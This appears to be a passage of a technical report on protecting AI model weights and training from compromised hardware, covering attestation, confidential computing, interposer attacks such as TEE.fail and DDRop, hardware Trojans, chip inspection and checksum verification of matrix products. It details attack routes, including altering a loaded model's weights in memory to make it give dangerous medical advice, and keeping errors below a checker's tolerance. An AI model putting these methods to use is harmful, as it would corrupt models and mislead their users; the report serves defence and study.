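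Attestation protects the model only if hardware that fails the check is denied access to it. NVIDIA's reference design therefore includes a service that withholds the keys until the hardware has passed. An operator who only logged the result would learn that a GPU had failed after it had received the weights.

An isolated cluster also needs its own verifier. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside. A cluster built that way couldn't consult NVIDIA's online service, so its staff would have to bring in the reference values and run the comparison themselves. An intruder who took over the verifier could approve any accelerator.

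Two open standards cover parts of this process. SPDM, from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages that one component uses to request another's certificate and measurements and to set up an encrypted session with it. NVIDIA's GPUs use SPDM. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a published design for a root of trust that any company can build into its chips. Outsiders can look for mistakes in Caliptra's code and circuits, but they can't tell from the published design whether a foundry built the circuits as drawn.

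### What confidential computing adds, and what it costs

Attestation proves which firmware started. Confidential computing then keeps the host's other software from accessing the data while the GPU works on it. In a paper on running trained models this way, Anthropic distinguishes hiding customers' questions and answers from hiding the model's weights. Either may matter to a company that rents its hardware. In an article on encryption in NVIDIA's Rubin systems, VentureBeat warns that weights often sit on machines shared between customers, where the cloud provider can inspect them.

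On the H100, the encryption covers the connection between the host and the GPU. NVIDIA added encryption of the NVLink connections between GPUs with Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, and extended it to a whole rack with Rubin. These measures protect data from someone who taps a cable. They also let accelerators block data exchange with a chip that has failed attestation, since a compromised chip might otherwise read its neighbours' memory.

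The slowdown depends on how much data crosses the encrypted connections. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay later requests. Arithmetic inside the GPU also runs at normal speed, since HBM stays unencrypted. On the H100, data moves slowly between the GPU and the host because the CPU has to encrypt it. When NVIDIA introduced the feature, it reported a speed of roughly 4 GB a second on that connection, which was built for about 60.

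For Llama 3 405B, this would hardly have slowed the transfer of training text, because one group's share of a training step was only about half a megabyte. Gradients would have been a bigger problem. Sending them for one chip's 6.3 GB slice through the host at 4 GB a second would take 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds over the chip's own 400 Gbit/s network link. A whole training step took about six seconds at the speed Meta reported, so the delay would be serious even if some of it overlapped with computation. Newer GPUs avoid much of this delay by encrypting in dedicated circuits, and NVIDIA advertises nearly the same speed for Blackwell with or without protection. That is the vendor's own figure, and a training run with heavy traffic between servers would be a harder test than answering customers' questions.

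### Tampering that a valid report can miss

A valid attestation report shows that someone with a genuine chip's key signed a list of approved firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is, though NVIDIA offers a separate, optional location check. How much the attestation report reveals about tampering depends on what the attacker changed.

| What the attacker did | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
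| Fitted a counterfeit card with no valid key | Yes |
| Installed firmware without the vendor's signature | Yes, if the chip runs it at all |
| Signed malicious firmware with a stolen vendor key | Yes, unless the attacker also changed the reference values |
| Hid malicious code in an official release | No, because the reference values would match it |
| Exploited a flaw in approved firmware after start-up | No |
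| Extracted a genuine chip's identity key | No, because the attacker could sign any report |
| Altered the chip's circuits | No |
| Altered a voltage regulator on the board | No, because the GPU measures only firmware |

A stolen firmware signing key is not enough by itself to defeat attestation. An attacker could use it to make a chip run their firmware, but the chip would still record that firmware's hash, which would not be on the vendor's list of reference values. The attacker would also need to get the hash onto the list, for instance by stealing the separate key that protects it. Slipping malicious code into the vendor's next release would be more effective, because the vendor would then publish the matching reference values itself.

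Flaws in genuine firmware are probably the more common problem. The chip measures the flawed code correctly and the code matches the vendor's list, but the attacker then uses the flaw to take control. People outside NVIDIA have bypassed the firmware restrictions on some of its older cards, as Krohn described in 2026. Operators can reduce this risk by rejecting versions with known flaws, but they cannot screen out versions whose flaws only the attacker knows.

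Updating the reference values would not help against altered circuits. A chip with a hardware Trojan could hold a genuine key, load genuine firmware and sign a true report about that firmware. The factory might install the key after someone had altered the design, so the vendor would certify a compromised chip. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They ask chip makers to guard against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly, and buyers to physically inspect the hardware.

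### Changes after start-up

Most attestation covers only system start-up. Intel acknowledges a "notable gap" in checking what happens afterwards. Asking for a fresh report during a run would not close the gap, because the chip would sign the hashes it recorded at start-up, and these would still be correct.

In October 2026 Eclypsium, the security company behind the 2025 MegaRAC disclosure, published a demonstration of what an attacker could do in this gap. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the work, done on NVIDIA's computing platform, as a partnership with NVIDIA. The researchers remotely changed a model's weights after it had loaded. In one case, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack took less than a minute and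 the model's users saw no sign of it, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

Eclypsium's report uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the unchanged saved file and the altered model in memory (quoted in International Business Times, *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, 2026). The report also warns of subtler changes, such as a model that writes software becoming more likely to weaken a security check or choose an unsafe component (Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026). Geller identifies the host as the easiest target.

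The attacker must first gain access to either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, according to Kalaycı (2026) in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of CNN's reporting. The relevant protections must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block this route. Eclypsium answered that the controls protect a server only if the operator has configured them properly. Both can be right, because the demonstration shows what an intruder could do in a badly configured cluster but doesn't show a way around working protections. The number of badly configured AI clusters is unknown.

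Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells a product that checks the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, including NVIDIA GPUs and BMCs, and joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025. But two independent hardware security specialists reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible, and NVIDIA did not dispute that the attack works when the protections are off.

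The demonstration used a finished model. During training, the same change would often be short-lived, because in a layout like Meta's, updates from other chips would overwrite most of the altered weights at the end of the step. The damage would last only if it had already affected the gradients or if the attacker altered the weights that the chip itself updated. A compromised accelerator could do either without help from a DPU or BMC.

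Operators have some ways to check a system while it runs. Intel points to a Linux feature that measures files as the system opens them. This would record a malicious program started after boot, but not a model weight changed in memory. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a framework from the research organisation MITRE that treats the running system as a layer to verify separately from the hardware and the installed software. The Alliance also warns that monitoring software can give false results if an attacker has compromised it.

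An operator could check a finished model by periodically hashing the weights in memory and comparing the result with the saved file's hash. During training the weights keep changing, so the operator has no fixed reference to compare them with. The check would also have to run on something other than the suspect accelerator, because a compromised accelerator could return the expected hash whatever its memory contained.

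Restarting the hardware clears changes that exist only in memory and produces a new set of measurements. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped about every 2.8 hours on average. If Meta had rebooted and attested every GPU each time, an attacker whose changes couldn't survive a restart would have had to break in again several times a day. However, resuming training doesn't normally require a full reboot, and rebooting every GPU that often would waste computing time.

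### Physical attacks on the host's half of the evidence

Researchers have also forged the CPU's half of the evidence. In October 2025, they used an attack called TEE.fail to recover the key that Intel CPUs use to sign attestation reports. They placed a device called an interposer between the CPU and a DDR5 memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always encrypted to the same value, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out the key.

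With that key, an attacker can read or alter supposedly protected data while sending customers a valid assurance that the server is secure. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the attack works on every Intel CPU that supports TDX.

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's attestation scheme, without breaking into a GPU. NVIDIA's GPU reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker could use a valid report from a GPU elsewhere as evidence about the server under attack. An honest virtual machine connects only to the GPU it has checked, but if an attacker can forge the evidence about the virtual machine, there is no guarantee that it is honest. The model could then be sent to a compromised GPU or to one with no protection.

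A successor, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September 2026. It uses an interposer that the researchers built to drop some writes to memory, so the CPU reads old data where new data should be. The old data still decrypts correctly because the encryption in these systems doesn't check whether data is current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also lists Intel's Scalable SGX among the affected products.

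De Meulemeester and colleagues used this on Intel TDX in two ways. They switched a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode, which let the host read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the machine's attestation status did not change. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, so it passed attestation. A stronger memory-protection setting that Intel offers blocks the debugging attack but not the forged measurement.

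The parts for one device cost $159 when bought for a batch of ten, not counting development or assembly. The device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory. If one device per server were enough, the parts for the 16 servers that held one copy of Llama 3 405B would cost about $2,500. The attacker would also need control of each host's software, so getting access would be much harder than paying for the parts.

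Neither attack shows that an attacker can read a GPU's HBM this way. HBM sits inside the GPU's package, so an attacker can't easily insert a board between the memory and the processor. But a confidential virtual machine keeps the keys for the encrypted link to its GPU in its own memory, so an attacker who can read that memory may not need to attack the GPU itself.

Chip vendors generally treat physical attacks as outside their threat model. Thiergart and colleagues report this of commercial accelerators, and Intel and AMD took the same position on memory interposers in 2025. This is reasonable when the customer controls the building and knows who enters it. It is harder to defend for cloud computing. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. They add that someone could plant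 an interposer during shipping, before a data centre's guards could stop it.

### Chip features for defence against states

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard requires more than current accelerators provide. It assumes that the host may be compromised and that attackers may intercept the links or physically attack the chip. Some of its requirements would help more than others if the accelerator itself were compromised.

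| Required feature | What it should do | Effect on a compromised accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and attestation | Prove the chip's identity and firmware to other machines without relying on the host | Exposes changed firmware, but not changed circuits |
| Protected key storage | Keep identity and encryption keys where the host can't read them | Makes it harder for stolen or altered software to forge reports |
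| Memory isolation controlled by the chip | Deny the host access to the accelerator's memory | None, because the accelerator can still read its own memory |
| Encryption between chips | Stop anyone from reading or changing data on the links | Little, unless the chip fails attestation and loses its connections |
| Tamper protection | Detect physical interference and, where appropriate, erase sensitive data | Deters changes after manufacture |
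| Execution integrity | Run only authorised, signed code | Blocks unapproved programs, but not a Trojan |

Most security hardware concentrates on protecting the keys, but the draft extends tamper protection to the compute cores and memory because these hold unencrypted data. The draft also requires the chip to cut off the host's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting outgoing data before restoring access. If the host had access while the data was unencrypted, even briefly, it could copy the weights.

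NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the CPU's confidential computing for memory isolation and code verification, so an attack on the host like DDRop could undermine both. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control these protections itself.

They also want a defence against what they call composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, a training program may be allowed to copy weights into a buffer, and another routine may be allowed to send that buffer to a storage server. Each would pass a signature check, but together they could export the model. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

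One possible answer is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design based on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It doesn't require the customer to trust the CPU, and it lets the accelerator control access to its own memory. The accelerator's firmware also verifies the sequence of tasks, so an approved operation in the wrong place would fail the check. A company could instead combine many small operations into larger programs and verify in advance that these can't leak data, alone or together. That wouldn't require a new chip, but it would make the training software harder to write and change.

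Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to negotiate with chip vendors while the designs can still change. Ascend-CC's approach would help most against a compromised host. Its drawback when the accelerator is compromised is that it places more of the security inside the chip and leaves the host less able to notice what the chip is doing.

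## Can inspection find altered chips and boards?

Attestation can't reveal a change to a chip's circuits, so inspectors have to examine the hardware itself. They can check boards without damaging them, but the most detailed examination of a chip's circuits destroys the chip. It also requires the chip's original layout, which AI companies that buy their accelerators usually don't have.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Does the chip survive? |
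|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Trojans and mistakes in the design | Anything added later | No chip exists yet |
| Functional testing | Faults that appear in ordinary use | A Trojan whose trigger never appears in the test | Yes |
| Comparing power or timing with a known good chip | Large added circuits | Circuits smaller than the normal variation between chips | Yes |
| X-ray of the board and package | Extra, missing or swapped parts | Changes to individual transistors | Yes |
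| Layer-by-layer imaging | Added or replaced logic | Changes that look the same under the microscope | No |

### Checking the design before manufacture

Engineers can check a design by simulating it on chosen inputs or by using formal verification, which proves mathematically that the design always obeys a stated rule. Both methods depend on someone thinking of the right input or rule.

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to write such tests for NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has published. In their tests, the module that receives configuration commands passed 30 of 31 commands on to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The other command went to an unused address. This is a possible weakness, not a Trojan, and it matters only if an untrusted program can reach the module.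 Finding it required the design code, which a buyer of H100s does not have.

Someone at the foundry can still add a Trojan to a clean design. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to make layouts harder to alter, while three attackers tried to insert Trojans. The layouts were for a 7 nm process, the generation used for the A100. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so someone still has to check the finished chip.

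### Why small Trojans pass electrical tests

In functional testing, a tester feeds inputs to a chip and checks its outputs. If a Trojan's trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years on average to find it.

The tester could instead look for side effects. An added circuit takes up space, uses power and may delay nearby signals, so measurements of an altered chip might differ slightly from those of a good one. But good chips also differ from one another, because no factory makes all transistors exactly alike.

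*HAMLOCK* (2025), for example, added Trojans to designs for three chips that run trained image-recognition models. The Trojans work together with small changes to a model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, they increased the circuit area by about 0.1% at most. Power use rose by a similarly small amount on two of the designs. On the third, it rose by about 1% for the simplest Trojan and a few percent for a more complex one. The article says normal manufacturing variation would hide differences of this size, but it gives no figure for that variation.

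Suppose the power use of unaltered chips has a standard deviation of 5%, and a Trojan adds 0.1%. The Trojan's effect is then a fiftieth of the normal variation, too small to detect by measuring the power use of a single chip. If every chip in a batch had the Trojan, a tester could average measurements from many of them. The average of n chips has a standard error of 5%/√n, so the tester would need 10,000 chips for the Trojan's effect to be twice the standard error. Even then, a minor change at the factory could easily make two batches without Trojans differ by more than 0.1%. If only a few chips were altered, averaging would hide the effect.

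Comparing a suspect chip with a clean one is even harder for large accelerators. A Trojan with 10,000 transistors would add about 0.00001% to an H100's 80 billion transistors. Measuring one small region at a time would make the Trojan's share larger, but the tester would still need a clean chip for comparison, and there may be none if the foundry altered the whole production run.

To get around this problem, *Golden Gates* proposes that the designer build reference circuits into the chip, which inspectors can then compare with the rest of the chip under a microscope. A buyer can't add these circuits after manufacture.

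### Boards, packages and counterfeits

Boards are easier to inspect than chips. A buyer can photograph and X-ray every card, then compare it with others of the same model. This should reveal an extra flash chip for storing stolen weights, or a voltage regulator of a different make. Suppliers also substitute parts for ordinary reasons, so the buyer would need the vendor's help to tell a harmless revision from tampering.

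Software can do some of the inspection. A 2021 list of tools from FICS Research, a hardware security institute at the University of Florida, includes programs that identify the components in pictures of a board. Another tool uses electromagnetic measurements to recognise cloned chips and chips with false markings.

Many counterfeits are much cruder than a spy's work would be. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a consumer graphics card, bought as a broken card to repair, that had a fake GPU and swapped memory chips. A data centre would discover such a fake the first time it switched the card on. A spy's card has to work, so it would probably contain a genuine GPU and pass most counterfeit checks.

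X-rays show less of the inside of a chip. Fraunhofer IKTS's *Nanoanalytics for Microchips* gives the resolution of the institute's laboratory X-ray microscope as 30 to 40 nm, which is enough to show the larger metal wiring but not the transistors.

Researchers have imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nm, using X-rays from a synchrotron, a research facility the size of a large building. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, they first cut out a piece less than five thousandths of a millimetre wide. Imaging it took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The H100's processor covers about 814 square millimetres, or some 33 million pieces of that size. Imaging all of them would take roughly 150,000 years at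 40 hours each, or 3,700 years at one hour each. The Paul Scherrer Institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip without cutting out a sample, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nm.

### Imaging a chip layer by layer

The best public test of inspection on real chips is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They looked for changes to logic cells, which are small groups of transistors that each perform a simple operation. The cells sit in the lowest layer of a chip, so the researchers milled and etched away the silicon beneath them and photographed the exposed layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared each cell with the original layout.

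The test used four chips that one of the researchers had designed earlier. Nobody could add Trojans to finished chips, so he changed the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This creates the same mismatch between chip and layout as changing the chip would. For each chip, he made it appear that someone had added four logic cells in places meant for filler and replaced six others. The inspectors did not know where the changes were.

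| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. They also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. Dust and debris caused many of them. Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and software to improve the results.

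*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections between layers. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier team missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip.

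The original test placed its changes at random, but a skilled attacker would choose replacements that look like the original cells. Among the 28 nm cells, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs with the same pattern of vias but different functions. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. They designed a Trojan that swaps just two such cells and makes a small processor treat every program as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture it, but concluded from the existing images of those cells that an inspector would not see the swap.

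Other imaging methods can reveal differences in how the silicon was treated, which might distinguish some of these pairs, but imaging a whole chip this way would be very expensive. The designer can instead avoid using the nine cell types in these pairs. Doing so in the 28 nm processor increased its area, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

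### The smaller circuits in current accelerators

Accelerators now use much smaller circuits than any of these test chips. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as circuits shrink. That is plausible, but they studied only one set of cells at each size, and the 40 nm set had the fewest close matches.

Laboratories can take apart chips with features closer in size to today's. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, ground a chip's silicon down from the back and removed its layers with a beam of argon ions. Their images showed individual vias. But some areas wore away more slowly than others, and uneven contrast in the images made it very hard for conventional software to trace the wires. DiBattista and colleagues report that AI methods looked more promising.

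Much of the work came from a project of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The project aimed to fully analyze 10 nm chips, so a well-funded government laboratory could probably examine a chip of roughly the A100's generation. DiBattista and colleagues didn't plant any changes, so their work doesn't show how many an inspector would find.

Large chips are also harder to inspect. Puschner's team needed 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, a single microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph one layer of an H100, and the inspection would produce some 300,000 false alarms. The faster microscope that DiBattista and colleagues used would reduce the time, but the H100's finer circuits would add to it.

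### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

Inspectors can destroy only a sample of the chips and must judge the rest from that sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends a method called cut-and-choose, in which the buyer picks chips at random to destroy and uses the others. The supplier must not know in advance which chips the buyer will pick.

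If inspectors destroy a fraction f of the chips, each altered chip has a chance of 1 − f of escaping. With k altered chips, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips.

| Altered chips | Chance of finding one by destroying 1,000 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 3,000 |
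| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| All of them | 100% | 1 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, the 63% chance would fall to 39%. A sample of 1,000 is unrealistic, since photographing that many H100s would take about 3,500 years of microscope time at the speed of the 28 nm test. If inspectors destroyed only ten chips, they would have about a 1% chance of finding any of 100 altered ones.

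Sampling would work better against an attacker who needs many altered chips. Stealing every weight of Llama 3 405B from the accelerators alone would require altering at least 128 of the 16,384 that Meta used to train it. If inspectors had destructively tested a random 1% of the chips before installation, they would have had a 72% chance of catching at least one of those 128. But an attacker who could take over a host from a single accelerator might need only one altered chip, which would have a 99% chance of escaping the same inspection.

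If a foundry has put a Trojan in every chip of a design, rather than only those in a single shipment, inspectors need to examine just one chip. They have to compare it with the original layout, because other chips from the same run would contain the same Trojan. Puschner and colleagues assume that this layout is clean. If someone hid the Trojan in the design itself, the chip would match the layout and the comparison would miss it.

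If only one shipment was altered, inspectors could compare its chips with clean ones from elsewhere, so they might not need the layout. But they would have to pick an altered chip to examine. Destructively inspecting one chip from every crate would catch an attacker who had replaced a whole crate, but would probably miss one who had swapped a single card. Sealing crates, guarding them in transit and X-raying every card are more practical defences against a single swap.

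### What a buyer can check without the design files

Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, AI companies would test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but the draft doesn't set a sample size. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip produces valid attestation reports and that it rejects unsigned firmware. A buyer doesn't need the design files to run these tests, and could run them on every card because they don't damage anything. However, a chip with a dormant Trojan could pass all three.

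The draft recommends physical inspections of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Buyers should also verify where components came from and look for counterfeits. They can do much of this themselves or hire a laboratory. These checks should catch many changes to boards, but they would not show whether the chips' circuits match the design.

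The draft relies mainly on the chip makers' own anti-tamper measures to protect the circuits. A buyer can require these measures by contract, and the draft calls for the same terms to bind subcontractors. But the buyer can't easily tell whether a foundry in another country has followed them.

A buyer could ask the vendor to let an independent laboratory compare randomly chosen chips with the confidential layout. This would give some protection against a dishonest foundry, but not against someone who altered the vendor's design. Vendors may refuse because the layout is among their most valuable secrets. Google and other companies that design their own accelerators are better placed because they can check the design, leave out lookalike cells and arrange the imaging themselves.

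## Can the computation itself be checked?

An operator can also check an accelerator's results without knowing anything about its circuits. The same check can catch a wrong gradient whether a Trojan, malicious firmware or a factory defect caused it, but checking results doesn't detect theft. The check should run on another machine, because a compromised accelerator could report that its own results had passed.

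### A random test for matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Repeating every multiplication to check it would double the work. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that requires much less computation.

Suppose a chip returns C as the product of matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match. For example, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 2], where semicolons separate rows. The correct product is [4 4; 10 8], but the chip returns C = [4 4; 10 9].

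| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

Half of the possible lists expose the error, and at least half would expose any other wrong product. For any wrong entry in C, switching the matching number in r between 0 and 1 while the rest of r stays fixed changes the gap between the two sides, so the sides can match for at most one of the two choices. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

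Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and one trial takes about 6n². For n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3 405B, 20 trials would take 0.4% as many operations as the multiplication.

Moving the data to the host takes longer than the arithmetic. At full speed, an H100 can multiply two 8,192-wide matrices in about a millisecond. Sending both inputs and the result to the host would take about seven milliseconds, even at the connection's design speed of 60 GB a second. An operator who doesn't trust the chip could therefore check only a sample of its matrix products by sending them to the host.

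The checker must also keep r secret until the chip has delivered C. A malicious chip that knew r was (1, 1) could add 1 to one entry in a row of C and subtract 1 from the other without changing Cr. The chip must also pass the same C to the next layer, because otherwise it could send a correct version to the checker and a corrupted one to the next layer.

### Checksums and their cost

In 1984 Huang and Abraham proposed a similar check that always uses a list of ones. The software adds a column to B containing the sum of each of B's rows. Multiplying A by the enlarged B gives C plus an extra column, which should equal the row sums of C. In the example, the extra column is (8, 18) but the row sums are (8, 19), so the second row contains an error.

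*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how a second checksum can locate the error within the row. The software multiplies each entry by its column number before adding. In the example, this sum should be 26 for the second row but is 28. Dividing this difference, 2, by the first checksum's difference, 1, gives the column number, 2. The software can then subtract 1 from that entry without repeating the matrix multiplication. This works only if the row has a single error.

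Several teams have measured how much checksums slow down calculations on real accelerators. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) reports that multiplication with checksums was 8.9% slower on average than NVIDIA's software, in tests on T4 and A100 GPUs. On Huawei's Ascend 910B, Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 12%, compared with an overhead of more than 200% for duplicating the calculation. *ATTNChecker* (2024), which protects the attention calculation, added 7% to the time taken by a whole training step.

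These methods usually require changes to the multiplication software, which NVIDIA does not publish in full. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) avoids this by checking each product after NVIDIA's unmodified software has computed it. On an H100, the multiplications took 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds and the checks took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds. The method is least beneficial for small products. In a separate test on one layer of Llama-2-7B, the check took longer than the multiplication.

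A chip designer could build the check into the hardware instead. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) estimates that this would add 5.3% to the area of an attention accelerator and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

All of these checks run on the accelerator they are checking, which makes sense for accidental faults, but a compromised accelerator could skip the check or falsify its result. It could also exploit the fixed list of ones, because adding 1 to two opposite corners of a square of four entries and subtracting 1 from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. To guard against an attacker, an operator would need to use a random list and run the check on a separate machine.

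### Rounding hides small errors

Real chips round their results, so even uncompromised chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. GPUs with different numbers of cores split long sums differently, so they add the numbers in different orders.

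Rounding rules differ too, even between generations of chips from the same maker. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), the B200 cuts off a sum's extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. In one simulated high-precision calculation, its error was about a hundred times that of the much older V100, possibly for this reason.

The checker therefore has to allow a small difference, called a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) measured how much this matters for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. A bfloat16 number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Khosla set a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million products, then flipped bits in products of 4,096-wide matrices on a T4 GPU.

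| Bits flipped | Effect on the number | Caught after one flip | Caught after four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Swaps plus and minus | 78% | 100% |
| Upper exponent | Multiplies or divides it by at least 65,536 | 83% | 100% |
| Lower exponent | Multiplies or divides it by 2 to 256 | 69% | 98% |
| Upper mantissa | Changes it by about 3% to 49% | 5% | 12% |
| Lower mantissa | Changes it by about 0.4% to 3% | 0% | 0% |

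A tighter tolerance would catch more errors but raise more false alarms, and one false alarm per million multiplications is already a lot for a large cluster. If each of Meta's 16,384 GPUs did a thousand multiplications per training step, the cluster would have about 16 false alarms per step. The operator would have to repeat those multiplications to rule out a real error.

Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance from the numbers in each matrix. Their method caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, whereas Khosla caught 83%, so detection rates evidently depend on the data and method. But in 4,096-wide matrices with one type of data, the method missed every flip that multiplied or divided a value by 16. Gao and colleagues estimate that a check could detect errors about a thousand times smaller if it ran before the chip rounded its 32-bit result to 16 bits. Napolean and colleagues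 run the check before rounding by having the GPU output the 32-bit result, which adds memory traffic.

Checksums did badly on real faulty hardware. Ma and colleagues added them to training on their fifteen faulty servers, using 32-bit numbers so that the standard tolerance was valid. The checks flagged errors frequently on only one server. The other errors may have been too small to detect, or may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The extra work may also have kept the chips from running hard enough to trigger the faults. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect such errors.

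An attacker who knew the check's tolerance could keep each error below it. Such errors, if they consistently pushed in one direction, could gradually move a model's weights.

### Making honest machines agree exactly

If uncompromised machines always produced identical results, the checker could set the tolerance to zero. Servers of one type can already produce identical results if the software fixes the order of operations, as it did in the experiments by Ma's team. Getting identical results from different types of GPU is harder.

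In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had one GPU train a model and another repeat the training as an auditor. Both calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removed most of the differences between their results. Occasionally the two results still fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the first GPU logged which way it had rounded, and the auditor followed the log in these close cases.

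Three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for a small image model and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The size of the log is a bigger obstacle for large models. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 MB per training step of 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a Llama 3 405B batch of 17 million tokens would need about 650 GB per step, and Llama's much larger layers would increase that further.

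*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) needs no log, because its software makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. With this software, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4. The software works only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. An H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about one-fifteenth the speed of the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. Training on several GPUs would also require fixing the order in which they combine their gradients, which the paper leaves to future work.

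They also describe how a slow but trusted computer can settle a disagreement between two fast machines:

1. Both machines record hashes of the training state at intervals.
2. The trusted computer finds the first pair of hashes that differ.
3. Both machines rerun that interval and record hashes more often, until only one training step is in dispute.
4. They compare hashes for each operation within that step.
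5. The trusted computer repeats the first operation on which they disagree.

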